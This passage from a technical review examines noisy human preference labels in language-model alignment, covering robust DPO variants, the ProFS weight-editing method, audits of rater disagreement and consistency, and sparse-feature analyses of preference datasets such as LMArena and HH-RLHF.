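In their experiments, ℓ_flip had a higher win rate than robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had preferred because they considered ℓ_flip biased. Averaged over HH and TL;DR at 0%, 20% and 40% flips, ℓ_flip won 85.9% of comparisons on Llama-3.2-3B and robust DPO won 84.7%. On Qwen-3-1.7B, the figures were 79.4% and 74.5%. In practice, ignoring labels that strongly contradict the model seems to work at least as well as giving them extra weight.

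Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained a small second network to weight each preference pair. Its inputs are the sum and the difference of the two responses' implied rewards. They had no clean labels to train it on, so they translated prompts into Chinese and back, and rewarded the network when the language model ranked the same response higher under both wordings. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the network gave intact pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41 on TL;DR and nearly equal on HH, at 0.52 and 0.50.

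The network can therefore distinguish flipped labels to some extent, mostly when there are few of them. But its training goal would reward a bias toward length as readily as good judgement, because a model that always prefers the longer response will also give the same answer after the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back.

The third study, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026), introduces RW-DPO, which gives each label its own flip probability and keeps it at zero unless the model clearly disagrees with the label. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and used a separate reward model to compare the results with those of DPO trained on the original labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO won 34.5% of these comparisons and RW-DPO won 55.1%. PLC-DPO, which sorts pairs into clean, flipped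 and tied, won 54.0%.

The table below gives win rates for the older methods. The flip rate is 40% in every row except the last, where it is 30%. In the Qu row, ties count as half a win and the opponent is DPO trained on the same flipped data, so DPO's own win rate is 50%. Win rates are comparable only within a row.

| Study, model and data | DPO | Label smoothing | IPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
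| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 82.7 | 58.9 | 82.9 | 83.2 | – |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 35.2 | 43.0 | 51.6 | 46.0 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 69.8 | 70.9 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 81.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 56.1 | 57.0 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 82.9 |
| Qu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 50.0 | 42.6 | 43.4 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | 34.5 | 29.9 | – | 40.0 | – |

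Robust DPO beats plain DPO in every row, though by only half a point in the first. Dr. DPO also beats plain DPO in every row that includes it. Label smoothing does worse than plain DPO in three rows and clearly better in one. This fits the theory, in which smoothing shrinks the reward gaps a second time instead of restoring them.

Beyond that, the rankings are inconsistent. Liang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both used Llama-2-7B, TL;DR and 40% flips, but IPO beat DPO by 16 points in the first study and lost to it in the second. The two studies used different judges and training set-ups, and those differences evidently mattered more than the choice of loss. In Wang and colleagues' study, whether Robust DPO or Dr. DPO does better also depends on the dataset. Most of these papers introduce a new method, which usually comes first or nearly first, so I would trust the broad pattern but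 not the order of the top methods.

A good score in a flip test also doesn't prove that a method found the flips. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu measured how much of each method's correction went to the labels they had reversed. For PLC-DPO, the share equaled the flip rate at 10%, 20% and 30%, as it would if pairs were corrected at random. They computed this from the finished model, and the corrections may have been better targeted earlier in training. Still, PLC-DPO did just as well with 30% of labels flipped as with none, and it beat DPO when none were flipped, so at least part of its advantage doesn't come from finding the flips.

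A larger share of RW-DPO's correction, between 26% and 51%, went to flipped pairs, but it flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11 to 13% of the intact labels. Some of these errors are unavoidable. The paper proves that even someone who knew a pair's true reward gap d, and considered a flip as likely as not, would misjudge a single label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That probability is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3.

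### ProFS: removing directions from a model's weights

Unlike these methods, ProFS, by Uppaal and colleagues, uses low-rank structure to separate noise from signal, and it provides the most direct test of that idea with flipped labels. In its factor model, the difference between two matched texts consists of a mixture of toxic directions, some amount of a direction μ common to all text, and noise. ProFS edits each of the model's upper layers separately, in three steps.

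1. Average the harmless texts to estimate μ, and remove from every difference vector the part that lies along μ.
2. Compute the SVD of the resulting difference matrix and keep the top k directions, v₁ to v_k.
3. Replace the weight matrix W with (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − v_kv_kᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix.

W is the output matrix of a layer's feed-forward block. After the third step, the block's output has no component along the removed directions. The edit requires no training and doesn't change how the model is run.

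Uppaal and colleagues checked what the directions meant by finding the vocabulary words closest to each. For GPT-2, μ matched commas, "the" and "and". The first two directions matched swear words and insults, the third matched words like "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth matched words like "nation" and "globalization". They kept only the first two, and a slightly higher rank would have started to remove ordinary topics.

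The factor model also explains why the method is called a denoised DPO step. In the paper's simplified version of DPO, each pair contributes a noisy mixture of the toxic directions and μ to the first update. DPO needs many pairs for the noise to average out, whereas the SVD extracts the shared directions at once.

To check this on GPT-2, they computed real first-step DPO updates from 8, 32 and 128 pairs and measured how much of each lay in the toxic directions. The share was well above that of a random matrix, and it grew with the number of pairs, as expected from the averaging argument. This supports the comparison for one step, but a full DPO run takes many steps, and the weight on each pair changes during training.

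### What the edit achieved

For the main test, Uppaal and colleagues gave each model prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier scored what it wrote. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the results were:

| Model | Pairs used | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4 | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
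| ProFS without step 1 | 500 | 9.9 | 94.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. ProFS removed almost twice as much toxicity as DPO with a quarter of the data, with a small loss of fluency. Fifty pairs were enough for ProFS to clearly reduce toxicity. On four larger models, with 6 to 7 billion parameters, ProFS was also nearly always more effective than DPO. Where it lowered a model's average score on seven standard tasks, the drop was at most one point.

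The last row shows the results without centring. When that step is skipped, the largest direction in the difference matrix is μ, the direction of commas and common words, so the strongest pattern was not toxicity even in data built around it. Removing that direction produced the lowest toxicity score of all because the model wrote gibberish. Anyone selecting by toxicity score alone would have chosen this broken model.

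Uppaal and colleagues then flipped up to half of the labels in the 500 pairs. DPO's results deteriorated, while ProFS's barely changed. When half the labels are flipped, they carry no information about which text is toxic, so ProFS can't have recovered that information from them. ProFS didn't need it, because flips leave the SVD unchanged. The experiment confirms the algebra and shows that the errors flips cause in μ do little harm, but it doesn't test whether low-rank structure can repair labels.

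A test of a broader preference used HH-Golden, a version of the HH data in which GPT-4 rewrote the preferred responses. With Mistral-7B and 500 pairs, the edited model beat the original in 78.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, against 74.1% for DPO. These pairs are closer to ordinary preference data than the toxicity pairs are, but the two responses still differ in a very regular way, because GPT-4 wrote only the preferred one. GPT-4o mini agreed with the HH-Golden labels 93.2% of the time. On ordinary HH pairs, the 50 online participants in *Aligning to Illusions* agreed with the recorded label only 56.1% of the time.

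### What would change with ordinary preference pairs

The toxicity test suited ProFS in three ways. First, toxicity was the main intended difference within each pair, because a program that steers a language model toward a chosen attribute wrote toxic counterparts to Wikipedia sentences. Second, the researchers knew in advance that toxicity was undesirable, and could check the directions against a list of swear words. Third, they wanted to erase toxicity, which doesn't require knowing which end of the direction is toxic.

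In ordinary data, where context doesn't cancel, the top directions are likely to be whatever varies most. If ProFS ran on many pairs like the Berlin Wall one, it might pick out length and formatting first and remove the model's ability to write headings. The SVD doesn't show whether that would remove a feature that misled the raters or one that readers needed.

Erasing a direction is also the wrong operation for most qualities that developers want. If one of the directions separated accurate answers from inaccurate ones, projecting it out would remove that difference without making the answers accurate. To push a model toward accuracy, or to build a reward model, developers need to know the sign of the direction, which a few dozen labels could supply. But somebody still has to pick out that direction from the others, and Uppaal and colleagues warn that editing methods of this kind are highly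 sensitive to the choice of directions.

A more informative test would run ProFS on ordinary preference pairs with known answers and compare the edited model with one edited along the same number of directions chosen using the labels. If the label-free directions worked as well, the intended signal would have to be among the strongest patterns in the data, a condition that was built into the toxicity experiment.

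### Errors unlike random flips

Experimenters flip labels uniformly because it is simple, and uniform flips happen to be the easiest errors to correct, since they don't change which response leads. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu ran simulations with a known true preference that show how much depends on this. They measured the overall error in the estimated preference as well as the error in its direction alone, which is what determines rankings. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the results were:

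| Method | Random flips: overall | Random flips: direction | Feature-dependent flips: overall | Feature-dependent flips: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

The feature-dependent flips were tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference, similar to a habit of judging responses by length. They increased the direction error by about 50%, and none of the corrections tested undid more than a small part of that increase. Even with random flips, the corrections mainly restored the size of the reward gaps and hardly improved the direction.

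Xu and colleagues tested language models on preference data in which the probability of a flipped label depended on the pair. Performance fell most for DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, while ROPO, label smoothing and robust DPO held up moderately well. Their own method, FA-DPO, predicted clearly higher flip probabilities for the flipped pairs. This is encouraging, but the experimenters designed the errors, and a method can look good when its assumptions match the design.

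The other difficulty is that the data marked 0% already contain noise, as Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both point out. If a dataset has an error rate e and an experimenter flips a further share ε of labels at random, the total error rate is e + ε − 2eε. With 25% errors to begin with, flipping 20% gives 35% and flipping 40% gives 45%, so tests marked 0% to 40% cover a much narrower range, from 25% to 45%. A correction that uses the experimenter's flip rate of 20% would also correct for too little noise.

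Real preference data can already contain label errors before any labels are flipped, so it is hard to tell why robust methods do better on unflipped data. In Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu's simulation, where the unflipped labels had no errors, robust DPO had an error of 0.445 and an uncorrected fit had 0.162, so correcting for noise that wasn't there made the result worse. On real data with no added flips, robust DPO often helps. This could be because it corrects existing label errors or because its loss has a side effect on training. Gao and colleagues' design could distinguish these explanations, because its labels come from a reward model and have no errors by that model's standard. If a robust method still beat DPO on those labels before any were flipped, its lead would have to come from something other than noise correction.

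*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the HH data are noisy even before any are flipped on purpose. If those errors were uniform random flips, no model could predict more than 61% of held-out labels. But Dr. DPO, trained on the original HH labels, predicted 66%. Either the estimate is too high, or some of the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

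## Audits of comparisons labelled more than once

Flip experiments add known errors to labels that already contain an unknown number of them. Collecting several labels for the same pair helps estimate that unknown number. Auditors can compare labels from different people to measure how much raters disagree, and have the same person label a pair twice to measure how consistent that rater is. Auditors need both measurements, because two people with identical tastes can still disagree if each answers inconsistently.

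### Pairs that split the raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets for *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators answer on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two responses' scores serves as the preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues put them back.

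They call a pair "diverging" if raters disagree about which response is better and at least one has more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

They also report weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

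κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' answers to the same pair) / (the same average if answers were matched at random).

Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between two raters as the square of the number of steps between their answers. "A much better" and "A slightly better" are one step apart and count as 1, while "A much better" and "B much better" are four steps apart and count as 16. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so disagreement is still 73% and 61% as large as if answers were paired at random. Kappa weighted this way is roughly the share of the variation in answers that two raters have in common. If the rest were independent noise, averaging the answers of four MultiPref raters would raise that share from 27% to 59%.

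Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagree, and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then categorized 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
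| Verbosity | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| What the model is able to do | 4 | 4 |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Two different refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

They conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes.

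The table is better evidence of how the responses differ than of why the raters disagreed. It has no category for raters' mistakes, since "errors" means mistakes in the responses. It also covers only diverging pairs. Responses often differ in length even when raters agree, so the 38% for verbosity means little without the same figure for pairs on which raters agreed.

Random flips could also produce this much disagreement. If four raters shared every preference and each flipped 12% of their labels, 39% of pairs would have at least one dissenting label. This comparison is only approximate because it ignores ties and the exclusion of slight preferences. Pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite responses are stronger evidence of real disagreement, since near-ties should rarely produce them.

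### How reward models score split pairs

Ideally, a reward model would score two responses similarly when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated scores gave an average reward gap of 1.57 for pairs on which raters agreed, 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 for pairs that most raters called a tie. The gap for sharply divided pairs was therefore closer to the gap for agreed pairs than to the gap for ties.

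Training on every label instead of the majority label made the Bradley-Terry model less certain in general, but no better at recognizing pairs that divide annotators. On MultiPref, the model's average confidence in its own winner fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and from 66% to 58% on pairs they agreed were ties.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean reward and a spread for each response. When a rater compares responses A and B, the model treats the answer as depending on a random draw of the gap between their rewards. A gap smaller than 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference for the response with the higher reward, and a larger one is a significant preference. Suppose A leads by 0.5 on average. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of raters significantly prefer A and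 almost nobody significantly prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, 31% significantly prefer A and 16% significantly prefer B. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares match the recorded labels.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models, with a small reward gap treated as a sign of divergence, scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The distributional model scored 0.615 on MultiPref, and a version that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both gains over Bradley-Terry are about 0.16. Accuracy in predicting the preferred response stayed at 66% on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 the better detector was about two points less accurate than a Bradley-Terry model.

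A wide spread of labels on a comparison can arise because raters have different tastes or because they answer inconsistently, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell which. The same limit applies to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), whose method also learns from the split among the labels on each comparison.

AI judges pick a winner about as often when human raters disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, a standard judging prompt produced a winner for 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed and 73.8% of pairs where they diverged. When raters were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Data labeled by such a judge would show a consistent preference for compliance where people disagreed.

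### The same rater, asked again

Repeated pairwise choices by the same person are rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated their comparisons preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They made the same choice again in 74% of cases where they had first called the response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

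If each rater had a stable preference and flipped labels at random, 68% agreement would imply a flip rate of 20%. Given sampling error alone, the rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. Some raters may also have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

Two people with identical tastes who were each this inconsistent would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. With four such raters, 59% of pairs would have at least one dissenting label, more than the share of MultiPref pairs whose labels diverge. The two datasets differ too much to conclude that MultiPref's raters have the same tastes, but the raters' disagreement can't count as evidence of different tastes until someone measures how consistent each rater is.

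Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. This suggests that people can judge pairs of responses consistently, although similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

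Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. AI judges also contradict themselves. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge tested on the MT-Bench benchmark, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

### Similar prompts, different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in numerical ratings instead of pairwise choices. They used PRISM's scores for responses and PluriHarms' scores for the harmfulness of prompts, both on 100-point scales. Few raters scored an identical item twice, so the researchers used text embeddings to find similar prompts, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true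 of 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check in the same paper, also with a similarity of 0.9, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, so the two counts must use different sets of pairs. The similarity measure compares only prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the others, the rater may have found one response better.

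The 673 PluriHarms observations come from 100 raters and only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, one prompt asks for something worse than the other, so the scores should differ. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the other three pairs equivalent in meaning, yet 16.7% of the ratings for those pairs differed by more than 30 points.

One of the three pairs asks in two ways how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the two versions 100 and 0, and the averages over all raters were 79.6 and 64.7. In another pair, which asks how to find weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. Averaging over raters would remove the scatter in the app question but not the 15-point shift in the reactor question. That shift may not be due to wording alone, because one version mentions ignoring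 alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown.

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points, which they sorted by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
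| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large reversals happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the sample excludes everyone who gave similar scores twice. The labels in the first column are also interpretations. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they defined that category by the lack of a plausible reason for a preference. A rater might have scored the same greeting differently because the surrounding conversations had gone differently, or because the rater had become stricter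 overall, a shift that cancels out in pairwise choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that less consistent raters tend to give lower harm scores. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of prompts. Raters whose scores varied more within themes gave lower harm scores overall (correlation −0.65), and the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the other half.

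No rater repeated an item in this analysis. A theme can include mild and severe prompts, and a careful rater should give them different scores. Someone who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 also has little room to vary, so part of the correlation could come from the upper limit of the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, groups of five raters voted on whether each prompt's harm exceeded 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the result for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11%. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The simulation also doesn't show which majority was right, and the paper leaves open whether filtering would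 improve a reward model.

### Weak preferences or none

The main alternative to their view is that richer noise models can account for these inconsistencies. Such a model could give each rater an error rate and each item a difficulty, and treat unsteady choices as weak preferences. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts would then have a reward gap of 1.1 in favor of A.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences, but object that it doesn't separate them from answers with no preference behind them (non-attitudes) or answers that follow the wording or order of the options (artifacts). They think developers should treat each kind differently, by excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that elicit constructed preferences, fixing the task or screening raters when there are artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

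For pairwise labels, I think each side is partly right. A rater with no preference and a rater who finds the responses exactly equal both choose at random, and a noise model describes both with a reward gap of zero. Collecting more labels won't tell them apart. A gap of zero is correct if raters understand both answers and find them equally good, but it could be badly wrong if they can't judge a technical answer, in which case an expert should label the pair instead. The "unsure" or "cannot judge" option that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would help more here than another noise parameter. A consistent effect of wording is harder for a noise model to handle, because the model would treat it as a preference unless its inputs included the wording each rater saw.

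Ghafouri and colleagues also address the objection that inattentive raters explain most of the inconsistency. They reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. They answer the objection that repeated labels cost too much by saying that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in RLHF data generally, or how much they harm trained models.

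Wu argues more strongly that people construct their preferences while labeling. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between two responses and then explained their choices. On some explanation pages, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. But the page showed only one response, so they may have forgotten which text they had picked, and they might still have made the same choice if asked again.

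Asking raters to review their labels could separate mistakes from real disagreement more directly. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items and gave reasons for their labels. They then judged whether their own and each other's reasons supported the labels. Mistakes often looked like legitimate variation. Doing the same with MultiPref's diverging pairs would test Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about taste. The results would also matter for personalized models fitted to PRISM, which treat a rater's scores as evidence of a stable taste.

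### Testing the assumptions about errors

The simplest noise corrections assume that labelling errors don't depend on a pair's content. If random flips at a single rate caused all disagreement, the text wouldn't help predict which pairs get conflicting labels, and AUROC would stay at 0.5. The distributional models score 0.615 and 0.648, so random flips can't be the only cause. Labelling errors may still be independent of content, because near-ties and differences in taste also make disagreement predictable.

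However, how close the responses are in quality may not be the main reason labels disagree. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared expert and crowd labels in MultiPref and found that the two groups' majorities differed about equally often whether the models that wrote the responses were close in quality or far apart. This evidence is indirect, because models of very different quality can still write equally good responses.

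Human errors don't seem to favor either position, at least on average. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order of responses was random, people chose the second one almost exactly half the time. All three AI judges favored the second response, and claude-sonnet-4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The three AI judges that Jha tested reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the responses swapped places.

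Without known answers, it is harder to check whether labelling errors favour one kind of content. The AI judge clearly prefers compliance, but people disagreed about those pairs, so calling this preference an error requires deciding what the labels should measure. The evidence that human raters favour one kind of content is mostly the −0.65 correlation and the reactor question, and both have other explanations.

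Estimating reliability from agreement assumes that raters make errors independently. Jha examined 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2% of these pairs, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. Jha takes this as evidence that it matters whom a developer hires. But if there were no ties, the same figure would arise from interchangeable raters who each independently flipped 18% of labels. A better test would check whether an expert agrees with another expert more often than with a crowdworker. If so, members of each group share something beyond the answer common to both groups.

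The AI judges in *Automated Concept Discovery* agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people about 70%. Under the agreement formula, independent errors would produce these rates if the judges were right 89% of the time and the people 76%. The judges could also agree more with one another because they share habits that people don't have. Jha's three judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. If errors were independent, the formula would imply that the crowdworkers were more reliable than the experts, but the judges and the crowdworkers may just share a bias.

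## Breaking real preference datasets into features

Repeated labels show how often raters disagree, but not which differences between the responses decide their choices. Two studies try to identify these by breaking the difference vectors of real datasets into features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few features in a larger set. Luo and colleagues use PCA.

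### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the two responses in a pair differ on it, and expressed if that difference predicts which one raters chose. Length, formatting and accuracy are measurable in the Berlin Wall pair. If both responses to every prompt were equally accurate, we couldn't tell from any number of labels whether raters care about accuracy.

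The preferences a dataset can measure depend on how its collectors obtained the responses. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction to start conversations that touch on values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt and was instructed to make their values diverse. Those responses differ more in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. The largest directions of a difference matrix therefore depend partly on choices the collectors made before any rater saw a pair.

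The method has three steps.

1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers. The autoencoder learns 32 features from the difference vectors (here the first response minus the second) and uses about four of them to rebuild each one. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the second does.
2. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what sets the responses apart. Another model uses that description to mark which response has more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The feature stays in the analysis if those marks correlate significantly with its values.
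3. A logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to the label: P(first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ). Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, which keeps the effect of length apart from the effect of the feature.

Only the third step uses labels, so flipped labels can't change the features, just as they can't change an SVD. Random flips would only shrink β toward zero.

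The check in the second step is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average correlation over all features was 0.33. A description such as "refuses user's request" is therefore only approximate, and Movva and colleagues advise reading the underlying pairs before relying on it.

A separate check used explanations that some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features. For four randomly chosen inactive features, the figure was 33.3%, so roughly half of the matches could be coincidence.

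### How well 32 features predict the labels

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets and compared predictions on five of them. They scored predictions of which response won by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used above, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column in the table shows the 32 features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | 32 sparse features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Share achieved by the features |
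|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features reach 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The paper's headline figure of 67% is the mean of the last column, where the values vary widely. In LMArena, a few describable features predict the votes almost as well as a fine-tuned language model, but in HH-RLHF they miss most of what the reward model can predict. A regression on the full embedding difference also misses about half of that signal, so the small number of features is not the only reason. The difference vector leaves out the prompt, and adding terms that combine prompt and response raised the HH-RLHF figure from 0.647 to 0.674.

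These figures all measure agreement with the recorded labels, so a set of features could match the reward model perfectly and still consist entirely of spurious correlates.

Movva and colleagues also deliberately excluded the most obvious intended signal, correctness. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. They would probably have removed the Berlin Wall prompt. If correctness still influences some of the remaining choices, the regression can credit its effect to a feature that tends to accompany it, just as it credited quality's effect to format in the quality-and-format example when quality had no column.

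The number of features needed depends on what they are for. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier abstract on the same method, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict in six datasets. But Movva and colleagues found 72 distinct, describable features in Community Alignment when they gave the autoencoder 128 features, compared with 24 when they gave it 32. Averaged over the datasets, the larger sets predicted the labels no better. Responses evidently differ in many ways, most of which add little to predicting which response wins.

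A sparse table also needn't have low rank. Sparsity limits how many features each row uses, while rank limits how many independent directions the whole table uses. A table of 1,000 rows, each with a single nonzero entry in a different column, is extremely sparse but has rank 1,000. If the rows are instead nonzero multiples of one vector without zeros, the table has rank 1 and isn't sparse. The autoencoder's reconstruction has a rank of about 32 only because the researchers set the number of features to 32. Its success in predicting labels doesn't show that the part of the difference matrix it leaves out is small.

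### Formatting wins, refusals lose

LMArena collects votes from visitors to a public website, who compare answers from two anonymous models. The strongest features in this dataset, and some from other datasets, are listed below. Each feature's effect is the win rate of the response with more of it minus the win rate of the response with less, at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect (points) | Pairs in which it occurs |
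|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
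| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Because Movva and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses, an effect of −31 means the refusing response won roughly 34% of the time and its opponent 66%. In most of the pairs with the largest values, one response justifiably refuses a toxic request and the other complies. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles, found neither this pattern nor the preference for formatting in LMArena.

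LMArena and HH-RLHF reward opposite behavior on unsafe requests. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a reward model trained on both would learn a compromise that depends on how many pairs each contributes. The two refusal features aren't identical, because each dataset has its own autoencoder. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and LMArena but make it lose in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters like an informal tone, which PRISM raters dislike more than any of the other 11 features.

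The researchers picked these 12 features because they looked interesting, so the comparison can't show how common such conflicts are. The datasets also differ in prompts, raters and instructions. A joke that suits a Reddit thread may be a poor answer to a request for help, so both sets of labels could be right.

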